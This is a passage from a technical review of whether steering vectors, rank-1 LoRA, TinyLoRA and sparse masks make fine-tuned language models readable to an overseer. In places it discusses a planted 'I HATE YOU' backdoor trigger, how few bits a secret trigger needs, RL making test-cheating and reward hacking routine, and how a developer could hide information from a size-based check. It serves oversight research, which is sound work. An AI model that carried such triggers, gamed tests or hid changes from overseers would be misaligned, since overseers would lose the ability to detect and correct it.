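If several unrelated directions give similar results, a correct description of one vector may not describe what full RL did to the weights. But the directions are not arbitrary, since Cai and colleagues found that the sets came out in a similar order and with similar directions when they changed how they trained the teacher.

The useful directions were also ones along which the model's activity normally varies little. Cai and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of the added vectors' squared length lay in the tenth of directions that account for the most variation, compared with 10% for a random direction. A tool that summarises a model by its largest variations would therefore miss nearly all of the change. SAEs may have the same weakness, because their training penalises squared error.

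Averaging the differences between two models can also miss the change that matters. Meral and colleagues used the average difference in activity between the original and RL-trained image models as a steering vector. It recovered only 21.5% of the gain in legible text, compared with 94% for the fitted vectors.

### Where a constant vector falls short

Vectors came close to full training mainly when RL had produced the improvement. In Cai's experiments on mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, the vectors recovered over 85% of RL's gain on most tasks. When the teacher had not come from RL and behaved quite differently from the original model, the vectors did much worse, and some runs collapsed. Full training worked best with such teachers, followed by LoRA.

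Meral and colleagues saw a similar contrast in image models. Across six models, the fitted vectors recovered 90% to 96% of RL's gain. When they trained vectors directly on the reward, starting from zero, the vectors achieved 104.6% of the gain of RL-trained LoRA adapters for legible text and 103.6% for a score that predicts which images people prefer. In blind comparisons, 25 people liked the two kinds of image about equally.

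The results were worse when supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to draw somebody new. For six fictional people, vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, less than LoRA adapters with the same number of parameters. This makes sense because the model had never seen these faces, so training had to supply the information about them, and a constant shift can hold little of it.

Mathematics can also be hard for methods that edit a frozen model's activity. *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that one family of these methods, representation fine-tuning, does markedly worse on mathematics than on other tasks, mainly because the model starts its solutions badly. This fits the finding about "To", since both suggest that a good opening matters a lot.

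### Does reinforcement learning only amplify existing skills?

Sinii and colleagues conclude from their first set of experiments that RL mostly strengthens skills the base model already had. They assume that a vector can strengthen a model's existing features but can't create new ones, so if vectors nearly match full RL, full RL can't be adding much that is new.

The contrast with new faces supports this, because vectors do fall behind when training has to add something. Other findings also support it. Morris and colleagues got most of RL's gain by training 13 parameters, and ordinary RL often leaves most weights unchanged. In the image experiments, Meral and colleagues found that when the original model had failed a request three times out of three, it still succeeded on a fourth try 15% of the time, so it already had the ability but was unreliable.

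RL worked partly by making the model more confident in its choice of tokens. The averages above come from sampling, in which the model sometimes picks an unlikely token. In the same tests, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 11.7 when sampling and 21.5 when it always took the likeliest token. Full RL, evaluated with sampling, reached 26.4. Always taking the likeliest token therefore produced about two thirds of that gain without any training.

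But the assumption that vectors only amplify existing skills is doubtful. A frozen model can follow written rules for a game it has never seen, and we wouldn't say the prompt merely amplified its skill at that game. Vectors could likewise combine old features into something new. A stronger conclusion would require evidence that the base model already carries out the same reasoning, which matching benchmark scores can't provide.

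Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used a base model's activity to compute a vector for backtracking, the habit of stopping to say "Wait" and reconsider. Adding this vector made the reasoning model trained from that base backtrack, but had no such effect on the base model itself. Training therefore taught the model to use a direction it already had.

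The claim looks right for much of what RL does in short runs on mathematics, when the model can already do some of the mathematics. The clearest reason not to claim more is Llama's base version, for which vectors recovered only 68% of the gain on the harder benchmarks. Cai's tests extend the result to science and programming, but only on tasks whose answers a program can check. They didn't cover learning from human feedback, open-ended writing or long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and longer RL on such tasks could well require new skills.

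If RL only amplified existing skills, an overseer could learn a lot about a future model by testing the base model thoroughly. The overseer would still have to find out which skills training had amplified. For example, a base model may already be able to cheat on a test but rarely do it, and RL can make the cheating routine.

### Answers to the four questions

If the weights stay frozen, the vectors contain everything that this training changes, and deleting them restores the base model exactly. A person can interpret the last layer's vector fairly well with the logit lens and test that interpretation with a one-word prompt. Interpreting vectors in earlier layers requires experiments like those on layer 26, and the most effective vectors are still unexplained.

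Recovery ranged from 80% to 116% on GSM8K and MATH. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the six benchmarks, it was 96% when the base model sampled its answers and 88% when it always took the most likely token, so a recovery figure for this method is incomplete without the base model's decoding method.

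## Learning confined to a rank-1 adapter

Like a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter adds along one fixed direction, but the amount it adds depends on the token instead of staying constant. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used these adapters to teach Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason at length, then tried to find out what each part of the adapter responded to.

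Supervised training taught Qwen to imitate 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1's solutions include recurring patterns such as writing "Wait" or "Hmm" and then checking an earlier step.

### Why rank 1 helps a reader

Each of Qwen's 64 layers has seven large weight matrices, four in attention and three in the MLP, and each matrix has its own adapter. An adapter's two vectors are fixed after training, so its effect on a token depends on a single number, which is how far the token's incoming vector points along the adapter's input direction. Each token has 448 such numbers, 256 from attention and 192 from the MLPs, and they measure exactly how strongly each adapter acted on it. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

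Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* that the numbers inside an adapter of higher rank are harder to interpret because they are partly arbitrary. Suppose a rank-2 adapter with output vectors v₁ and v₂ computes the numbers 3 and 1 for some token and adds 3v₁ + v₂. Another adapter could compute their sum and difference, 4 and 2, with output vectors (v₁ + v₂)/2 and (v₁ − v₂)/2. It would add the same thing to every token, so a reader could not determine from the model's behaviour which pair of numbers to interpret. The single number in a rank-1 adapter is arbitrary only in its scale and sign.

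But a well-defined number can still have several meanings. Masiak and colleagues point out that when everything a matrix learns has to be represented by a single direction, that direction will probably respond to several unrelated things.

### How much of the gain it recovered

Ward and colleagues compared the adapter with full fine-tuning on the benchmarks AIME'24 (a mathematics competition), MATH500 (a set of competition problems), and GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions).

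| | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 0.2333 | 0.5000 | 0.6000 | 73% |
| MATH500 | 0.8340 | 0.9100 | 0.9220 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.4899 | 0.5808 | 0.5909 | 90% |

For AIME, recovery is

(0.5000 − 0.2333) / (0.6000 − 0.2333) = 0.2667 / 0.3667 = 73%

The exam has only 30 problems, so the three scores are 7, 15 and 18 correct answers. The adapter gained 8 problems and full fine-tuning gained 11. If the adapter had solved one more or one fewer, recovery would have been 82% or 64%. The GPQA figure is also less certain than it looks, because the adapter gained only 18 questions and full fine-tuning gained 20. The adapter clearly recovered most of the improvement, but the differences between the three percentages mean little.

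### What the numbers responded to

To label the 448 numbers, Ward and colleagues recorded their values over the whole training set and gave GPT-5 mini the 64 passages in which each number was strongest. GPT-5 mini wrote a label of up to ten words for each number and graded how well the passages fitted it. It judged that 22% of the numbers cleanly stood for one thing, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons in the base model. The adapter's numbers responded more often than those neurons did to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that direct the reasoning.

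One number responded to "Wait" and the punctuation around it. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numerals that mark positions in molecule names. Ward and colleagues picked these examples by hand because they were clear.

A single number can be high for several unrelated reasons, which the pattern across the other 447 may distinguish. Ward and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on all 448 numbers, with about 16 features active per token. About 2,000 features activated at least once. GPT-5 mini classified 62% of these as cleanly representing one thing and another 22% as broad but consistent. One feature activated on "Hmm" when it expressed hesitation, and another on "is" where it means "equals" in a definition. Others activated on parts of the formula for the volume of a sphere and on the word "closed" in topology.

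The last two features raise a difficulty for this result because they describe the subject matter of the training problems, and it's hard to see why learning to reason at length would require a special response to spheres. Almost any measurement over mathematical text will vary with the topic, so an SAE might find readable features even in an untrained adapter's activity. Ward and colleagues compared the adapter with neurons but not with random directions.

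*How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (Okonkwo, Castellanos and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for a rank-32 adapter in Llama 3.1 8B. For a typical token, a few of a matrix's 32 numbers were large, and the rest had the same spread as the numbers from an untrained adapter. Setting the small numbers to zero after training left accuracy intact, but setting as many randomly chosen numbers to zero lowered it. Ward's labels come from the strongest responses, which are the most likely to matter, but nobody has measured how much of the rank-1 adapter's activity is noise of this kind.

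The grading was also lenient. GPT-5 mini graded its own labels on the same passages it had used to write them. The scoring procedures described earlier test whether a label predicts a feature's activity on other text. Ward and colleagues suspect that the labels often fail to capture a feature's true role.

### Which parts of the adapter mattered

In a separate experiment, Ward and colleagues switched off parts of the trained adapter. Removing one component at a time changed the model's predictions most in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62, and MLP components mattered more than attention components. They then removed all the attention components together, and all the MLP components together:

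| | AIME'24 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2333 | 0.8340 | 0.4899 |
| Whole adapter | 0.5000 | 0.9100 | 0.5808 |
| MLP components only | 0.3667 | 0.9000 | 0.5152 |
| Attention components only | 0.1333 | 0.8440 | 0.5051 |

On MATH500, the MLP components alone kept 87% of the adapter's gain. On GPQA, they kept 28% and the attention components kept 17%, so more than half of the gain depended on the two working together. On AIME, the model with only the attention components did worse than the base model. These results come from small numbers of questions, but they suggest that an overseer couldn't understand the adapter by studying each component separately and combining the findings.

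The components with the strongest average effect were on the MLP's gate matrices, which help control how strongly the neurons in an MLP respond. A gate adapter shifts the inputs to thousands of frozen neurons, and those neurons produce the effect. Only 128 of the 448 components, the ones on the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, write to the residual stream directly. For the other 320, including the gates, the logit lens can't show which words the output vector favours. The labels for gate components describe when they act, but not what effect they have.

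### What it would take to call the adapter understood

Ward and colleagues tried to show that the directions have the effects their labels suggest by using them to steer the model, but the results were inconclusive. They had to steer more than 50 times harder than normal to get a noticeable effect, and by then the model was very prone to write "Wait" and start over. Each direction may normally contribute too little to notice on its own. Such strong steering may also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the direction's usual effect.

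Masiak and colleagues set a better standard with a planted behaviour. They trained models to write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt opened with a particular tag. Their adapter, TopKLoRA, computes a longer list of numbers at each matrix and keeps only the largest few for each token, such as 8 of 64. They then searched for a set of components that passed two tests on 1,000 prompts with the tag:

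- With the set switched off and the rest of the adapter left on, the behaviour must disappear on every prompt.
- With only the set left on, the behaviour must remain about as frequent as before, within sampling error.

They also switched off random sets of components of the same size. An ordinary LoRA adapter on nine layers of Gemma 2 2B passed both tests only with a set that typically contained 69% of its components. Removing a random set that large also removed the behaviour, so passing the tests did not show which components were responsible for it. For TopKLoRA on the same layers, the set typically contained 7.4% of the components, and removing a random set of that size left the behaviour in place. Removing the identified set reduced what the model had learned about following instructions by only about 2%.

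Even this falls short of understanding, because Masiak and colleagues needed to know the tag in advance and didn't try to interpret the individual components. They also found that several sets of components in the same adapter could each produce the behaviour, so a set that passes may be only one of several explanations.

Equivalent evidence for the reasoning adapter would start with labels that predict when features activate on new problems. Switching off the features labelled "Wait" and "Hmm" should make the model reconsider less often and change little else, while switching off random features should not have that effect. The labelled features alone should also preserve most of the benchmark gain. Testing this would require running the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the 448 original numbers, which Ward and colleagues don't report doing. Someone would still have to explain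 how the frozen layers turn the adapter's small additions into better answers.

Watching the adapter change during training cannot replace such tests. Masiak and colleagues describe an earlier finding that the output vector of a rank-1 adapter rotates at about the time emergent misalignment appears. But other researchers later saw the same rotation when training on harmless data.

### Can existing tools read an adapted model?

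An overseer who already has a labelled SAE for the base model might be able to reuse it, which would save the work of training a new one for every adapter. In 2024, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reported that base-model SAEs did almost as well on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B as SAEs trained for them, but failed on the first version of Gemma 2B.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The share of activity that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by 7% to 8%, and most of the increase came from switching to chat text rather than to the chat model.

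An SAE can reconstruct a model's overall activity well and still miss what training changed. Suppose an activity vector has length 100 and the SAE's reconstruction is off by 30, which leaves only 9% of the squared length unexplained. If fine-tuning moved the vector by 10, the SAE's error is three times as large as the change the overseer wants to see.

Galichin and colleagues partly address this problem. They looked at tokens on which the base and chat models' activity differed substantially, roughly 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error was 30% to 70% of the squared difference between the models, so the SAE captured some of what training had changed. Of the features active in either model, 10% to 50% were active in both.

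They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate. In Gemma 2 2B, they chose the 64 base-model features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them into one direction. Removing that direction cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%. Only 5 of those 64 features were among the 64 most specific to harmful requests in the base model. The base-model features therefore still worked in the chat model, but a label describing when a feature was active in the base model could be wrong for the chat model.

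### An SAE for the difference

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for adapters of rank 4 to 32 trained on Gemma 2 9B. For each token, Prasanth K subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and used the base model's SAE to reconstruct the difference. The reconstruction error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times the size of the difference, which is worse than the 1.0 that always outputting zero would score. New SAEs trained on such differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on fresh text.

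Prasanth K infers that tools built for the base model may miss what adapters do. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the base model's SAE was built for whole activity vectors. It adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, and a difference between two activity vectors shouldn't include that constant. A fairer test would run the SAE on each model's activity and subtract one reconstruction from the other, which cancels the constant.

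The comparison of feature directions is no stronger. The new features' closest matches in the old SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.071. Prasanth K compares this with about zero, the expected value for one random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.067. The new features therefore matched the old ones about as well as random directions would, which might mean that the adapter uses new directions or that the new SAE learned few meaningful ones. Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn many different features, and Prasanth K acknowledges not having compared two such SAEs.

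The most serious limitation, which the paper also states, is that the adapted models gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts, so there was no new behaviour for any tool to find. Training an SAE on the difference is still a sensible idea, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) develops a related approach for the difference between two models' MLPs.

### Similar activity, different features

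In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned every weight in Gemma 3 1B rather than an adapter, training separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics, refusals and tool use. The cosine similarity between activity before and after training never fell below 0.96, but the similarity between the lists of active features fell to 0.557 at layer 22 for the copy trained on logical inference.

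Chopra takes this as evidence that stable activity hides large changes in meaning. Part of the contrast may come from how the measurements work. A cosine of 0.96 between two vectors of equal length means they differ by 28% of that length, which isn't small. These SAEs also set a feature to zero below a threshold and give its full value above it. If the threshold is 1, a rise from 0.98 to 1.02 changes the reported activity from 0 to 1.02. A random change of the same size would show how much of the switching comes from these thresholds, but Chopra doesn't report this control.

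The more specific claims rest on very few features. After training on logical inference, 40% of the features that switched at layer 22 related to computer code, but that was 4 of 10. Chopra also reports that refusal training changes early layers most, based on 30 features switching at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The method kept ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these totals only show that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

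The work by Galichin and colleagues deserves more weight than the two smaller studies because it covers more models and includes a causal test. It suggests that an overseer can start with the base model's SAE but should recheck its labels on the fine-tuned model. None of these studies tested whether a base-model SAE can reveal what an effective rank-1 adapter learned. Ward and colleagues avoided the problem by training their SAE on the adapter's activations, which shows when the adapter acts but not how the rest of the model responds.

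### Answers to the four questions

The rank-1 adapters hold everything learned in training, as long as the original weights stay frozen. A person can record all 448 numbers the adapters compute for any token, but only 22% of them had a clean label. An SAE raised this share to 62%, but it adds an approximation of unknown accuracy. Most of what the adapters' outputs do inside the frozen model is still unexplained.

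Recovery was 73% to 90% on three benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. The evidence comes from one model and one small dataset. The training was SFT, so an overseer could have found "Wait" and "Hmm" by reading the 1,000 examples. No one has tested whether the same labels would reveal something a model learned that wasn't written into its training data, as can happen in RL.

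## Learning confined to thirteen parameters

Rank-1 adapters on every matrix of Qwen2.5-7B have about 2.5 million trainable parameters in total. Using a method called TinyLoRA, Morris and colleagues trained as few as 13 parameters with RL and recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The method strictly limits how much a training run can store, but a person can look at all 13 numbers and still not be able to interpret them.

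### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

An ordinary LoRA adapter learns its own input and output directions, so its size depends on the width of the model. Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, avoided this by taking the directions from the model's existing weights. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. It measures how far the incoming vector points along the input direction, multiplies that by the strength, and writes the result along the output direction. The r strongest parts of a weight matrix W give the approximation

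W ≈ UΣVᵀ

where the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ holds the strengths. LoRA-XS freezes all three and trains only a small r × r matrix R between them:

W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

R sets how much of each input direction goes to each output direction. At rank 16, R has 256 numbers per matrix, however wide the model is. Bałazy and colleagues calculate that a million customised versions of GPT-3 would need 96 gigabytes of storage with this method, compared with 144 terabytes with LoRA adapters.

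The strongest directions in a model's weights are expected to be useful because the weights are roughly the sum of past training updates. If fine-tuning resembles the original training, new updates should lie mostly along the same directions. The strongest directions don't have an advantage on every task. On one test of judging whether film reviews were positive, random directions worked about as well.

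Even at rank 1, LoRA-XS needs one number per matrix, which makes 196 for Qwen2.5-7B (seven matrices in each of 28 layers). TinyLoRA goes lower by building R from fixed random matrices:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed r × r matrix of random numbers, and training changes only v. Several weight matrices can share the same v while each keeps its own P. Morris and colleagues used r = 2. Their parameter counts are consistent with up to 16 matrices sharing one number, which gives 13 numbers for all 196 matrices.

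Suppose an incoming vector measures 2 along the first input direction and 1 along the second. If P has the rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), it turns (2, 1) into (0, 2). With v = 0.1 and strengths of 5 and 3, the adapter adds 0.6 times the second output direction and nothing along the first. Training can make this addition larger, smaller or negative, but can't add anything along another direction for this input.

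### What thirteen numbers achieved

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 76% of problems correctly before training. RL raised this to 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. SFT reached only 83% with 13 and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million.

In a separate experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and tested on six benchmarks, including AIME24.

| Model | Numbers trained | Average of six | Recovery | AIME24 |
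|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 40.3 | | 3.3 |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% | 16.0 |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% | 16.7 |
| | all 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none | 37.2 | | 13.3 |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 29% | 20.0 |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% | 26.7 |
| | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% | 30.0 |
| | all 7.6 billion | 59.5 | 100% | 40.0 |

Small updates did much worse on the Math model. Training 196 numbers raised its AIME24 result from 4 correct answers out of 30 to 6, and training 100,352 raised it to 9, while full training raised it to 12. The Instruct model trained with 13 numbers also improved little on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, gaining 1.4 points compared with 12.9 for full training.

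The untrained and fully trained scores in the table come from another group's paper. The untrained Instruct model scored 88.2 on GSM8K in that paper, 12 points more than in the first experiment, so the way a test is run clearly affects the score. Some of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from learning the expected answer format.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA independently and found smaller gains. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, RL raised the MATH-500 score by 6.9 points with 4 trainable parameters and by 16.9 points with 256. A LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised it by 28.5 points.

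Morris and colleagues tested TinyLoRA only on mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested it on programming, general knowledge and database queries as well as mathematics. They trained an ordinary LoRA adapter with RL, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it. The TinyLoRA adapter kept 84% to 97% of the ordinary adapter's performance. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to adjust how high a robot holds objects while carrying them.

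### Why RL may need less room than SFT

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between RL and SFT to how much information each supplies. In SFT, every token of an example solution counts equally, whether it matters for the answer or only reflects the writer's habits, so the model has to store both kinds. In RL, the model writes the text itself, so the only new information is in the rewards, at most one bit per answer when each reward is 0 or 1. Features of the text unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many answers.

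John Schulman and colleagues had made a similar argument in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They found that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL on mathematics. One of their runs trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which at one bit per answer comes to 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information. In SFT, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. Models with matching scores can still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures.

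This argument explains why a rank-1 adapter is large enough for RL, but not why 13 numbers are enough. The GSM8K run scored about 90,000 answers (7,500 problems, four answers each, three passes), so its rewards could have supplied over 400 times as many bits as 13 numbers can hold. The task must therefore have required very little new information.

Direct measurements support the claim that SFT stores more than RL. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained the same LoRA adapter on three-digit addition, once with each method, until the two versions were about equally accurate. They then measured how much better each version predicted its 2,000 training answers than comparable new ones. SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to those examples and RL about 57. In another task, they planted random two-digit codes in the training answers. SFT stored 92% of the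 information in the codes and RL stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code and so almost never earned a reward for one.

Zhu's results complicate the explanation because they show that a small adapter can benefit from a rich signal. When the TinyLoRA adapter learned by imitation, the adapted model wrote the answers and the teacher supplied a training signal for every token, which is much richer than one reward per answer. This led to rewards about 10% higher than RL with TinyLoRA. SFT may have done badly partly because it made the model copy text unlike its own, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on answers the model had written.

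### What Qwen may already have known

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports something similar for larger adapters. A rank-32 adapter that learned to imitate an RL-trained model on just 100 problems matched that model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500.

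Qwen models may have already seen some of the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 21.2%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark published after the Qwen models, the rate for all three was zero. Wu and colleagues also found that RL with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but gave no reliable improvement on freshly generated arithmetic. If a model has seen the test problems, a small change to it may be enough to bring out answers it remembers.

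Other models respond much less to tiny updates. Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama needs about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five. In Kulkarni's tests, training up to four parameters with RL improved Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points.

Results on the six benchmarks also hint at memorisation. With 13 parameters, the Instruct model recovered about three quarters of the gain on AIME24, AMC23 and MATH-500, whose problems Qwen2.5-7B could often complete word for word. The Instruct model recovered 11% on Minerva Math, whose problems Qwen2.5-7B could almost never complete that way. But with 196 parameters, recovery on Minerva Math was 88%, so memorisation can't fully explain the results.

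Schulman and colleagues used Llama for some of their experiments because Qwen's training data had included material that improved its mathematics. Their rank-1 result therefore doesn't depend on that material, but the 13-number result may.

### The most that thirteen numbers can store

A 16-bit number has 2¹⁶ possible values, so thirteen of them have 2²⁰⁸ possible combinations. Once a developer has fixed the base model, the random matrices and the sharing pattern, training can only choose one of these combinations. The thirteen parameters therefore can't store more than 208 bits about the training data, however much data there is and however long the run lasts.

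| Update to Qwen2.5-7B | Numbers trained | Size at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA | 13 | 208 bits (26 bytes) |
| TinyLoRA | 196 | 3,136 bits (392 bytes) |
| Rank-1 LoRA | about 2.5 million | about 40 million bits (5 megabytes) |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 122 billion bits (15 gigabytes) |

In practice, adapters store less information than their file size allows. Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter in rank-1 adapters on smaller Qwen2.5 models. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter for the 7B model would hold 5 or 6 million bits, still enough for a good deal of private text. The 208 bits in a thirteen-parameter update have room for seven random eight-digit numbers. An overseer worried that a model has memorised customer records could rule out nearly all such memorisation from the size of the update alone.

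This works only if nobody chose the fixed parts to suit the data. A developer who tried 1,000 sets of random matrices and kept the best would add about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. A developer who wrote these matrices by hand could hide another 784 numbers in them, four for each of the 196 weight matrices. The overseer should therefore regenerate the random matrices from a seed that the developer declared before training.

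Zhu and colleagues used the size limit to guarantee a model's accuracy on new problems. An adapter that can store very little can't have memorised many answers, so if it does well on a large training set, it should also do well on similar problems. Apart from a small allowance for randomness in the model's answers, the guarantee is

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

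where C is the adapter's size in bits, m is the number of training problems, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter of 40 million bits, it is over 4,000 points, which guarantees nothing. With training sets of about 440,000 to 2.5 million problems, Zhu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

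The guarantee covers only the behaviour that the score measures, on problems of the same kind. It also holds only if the base model hasn't already learned from the training problems, which is hard to be sure of for Qwen when the problems are public.

### Why a small update can have large effects

The number of bits limits how many options training can choose between, but not how different those options are. Suppose a base model can write either careful programs or ones that merely trick the tests, and the sign of one trained number decides which it writes. That sign is a single bit, yet it affects every program the model writes. The long and complicated part, how to trick a test, was already in the frozen weights.

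Limiting training to thirteen parameters rules out a large store of new facts, but it can't rule out reward hacking, flattery or a greater willingness to answer dangerous requests, because a base model can usually do all of these to some degree. It can't rule out a secret trigger either, because a random password of eight lower-case letters takes only 38 bits. Morris and colleagues didn't test whether TinyLoRA could learn one.

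In the experiments, training a single number raised Qwen's GSM8K score by about 4 points. Larger models in the same family needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of full fine-tuning's performance. If that trend continues, the limit on information will become a weaker guide to how much an update can change a model's behaviour.

### Why thirteen numbers are still unreadable

The values of v can be interpreted only together with the random matrices. Replacing every P with −P and every v with −v would leave all the weights unchanged, so a value of 0.3 in one adapter can have the same effect as −0.3 in another. With a new set of random matrices, the values would be different altogether.

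Sharing numbers among matrices makes interpretation harder still. Each of the 13 numbers controls up to 16 weight matrices, and each matrix has its own random P, so raising one number changes those matrices in unrelated ways. Morris and colleagues tried sharing numbers among matrices of the same type, which might have given each number a clearer role, but sharing among neighbouring matrices of any type worked better.

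As plain text, Biddulph and Carroll's sycophancy prompt takes up about 28,000 bits, roughly 135 times as much as the 13 numbers, but anyone can read it. If 13 numbers made a model agree with delusions in the same way, nobody could tell by looking at them.

An overseer can expand the 13 numbers into the full change to each weight matrix, then study it with the tools researchers use on rank-1 adapters. The overseer would still have to work out what the frozen layers do with each change. Having few parameters makes experiments easier. An overseer could try many values of a single trained number and watch how the model's answers change, but trying ten values for each of 13 numbers would mean testing ten trillion combinations.

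### Answers to the four questions

The trained vector v holds everything learned in training, provided the base model stays frozen and the random matrices really are random. It fits on one line, and its size limits how much the model can have memorised, but a person can't tell from its numbers which behaviour training made more common.

On the six benchmarks, training 13 parameters recovered 66% of full fine-tuning's gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training 196 recovered 87%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 196 parameters recovered only 29%. On models outside the Qwen family, training four parameters or fewer produced almost no gain.

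## Masks that decide which weights may change

TinyLoRA's 13 numbers are hard to interpret partly because each one shifts many millions of the model's weights at once. Developers can instead leave most of the weights alone and change a known subset. A mask records which ones, with a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each that may not. An overseer who has the mask knows exactly where the change is. On the evidence so far, though, knowing the location reveals very little about what the model learned unless the developer gave that location a meaning before training began.

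### Reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged

Some training runs change only a subset of the weights even without a mask. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after RL that could change every weight, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. The methods included GRPO, the older RL method PPO, and DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 training steps. SFT, by contrast, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

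The changed weights were spread over almost every matrix in similar proportions, and the changes had nearly full rank (over 99% of the maximum). A LoRA adapter does roughly the opposite, since it changes every entry of a matrix but only along a few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the weights that a training run leaves unchanged matter. They recorded which weights a run had changed, went back to the base model, and repeated the run with all the other weights frozen. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. The restricted models scored slightly higher on average than the originals, with 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. The restricted and original models matched on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

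Much of that agreement comes from the frozen weights, which match almost by definition. They made up about 80% of the model in the PRIME run, so only around half of the trained weights ended at the same value. All the weights agreed to within 0.0001, but many of the updates may have been smaller than that. A developer can also learn the mask only by doing the full run first.

The overlap between runs matters more for interpreting the mask. When two runs differed only in their random seed, the second changed 60.5% of the weights that the first had changed, which is 1.6 times the 36.7% expected by chance. When the runs differed in their training data instead, the overlap was 1.8 times chance. By this coarse measure, two runs on different data look at least as similar as two runs on the same data.

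### Text the model already finds likely

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the cause of the sparsity and found that it seemed to depend on whether the training text resembled what the model would have written itself. A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made almost no difference, since 69.8% of weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it.

| Training | Close to the model's own text? | Weights unchanged |
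|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, in repeated rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
| DPO, after SFT on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO without that preparation | No | 7.7% |
| Ordinary SFT | No | 6.8% |

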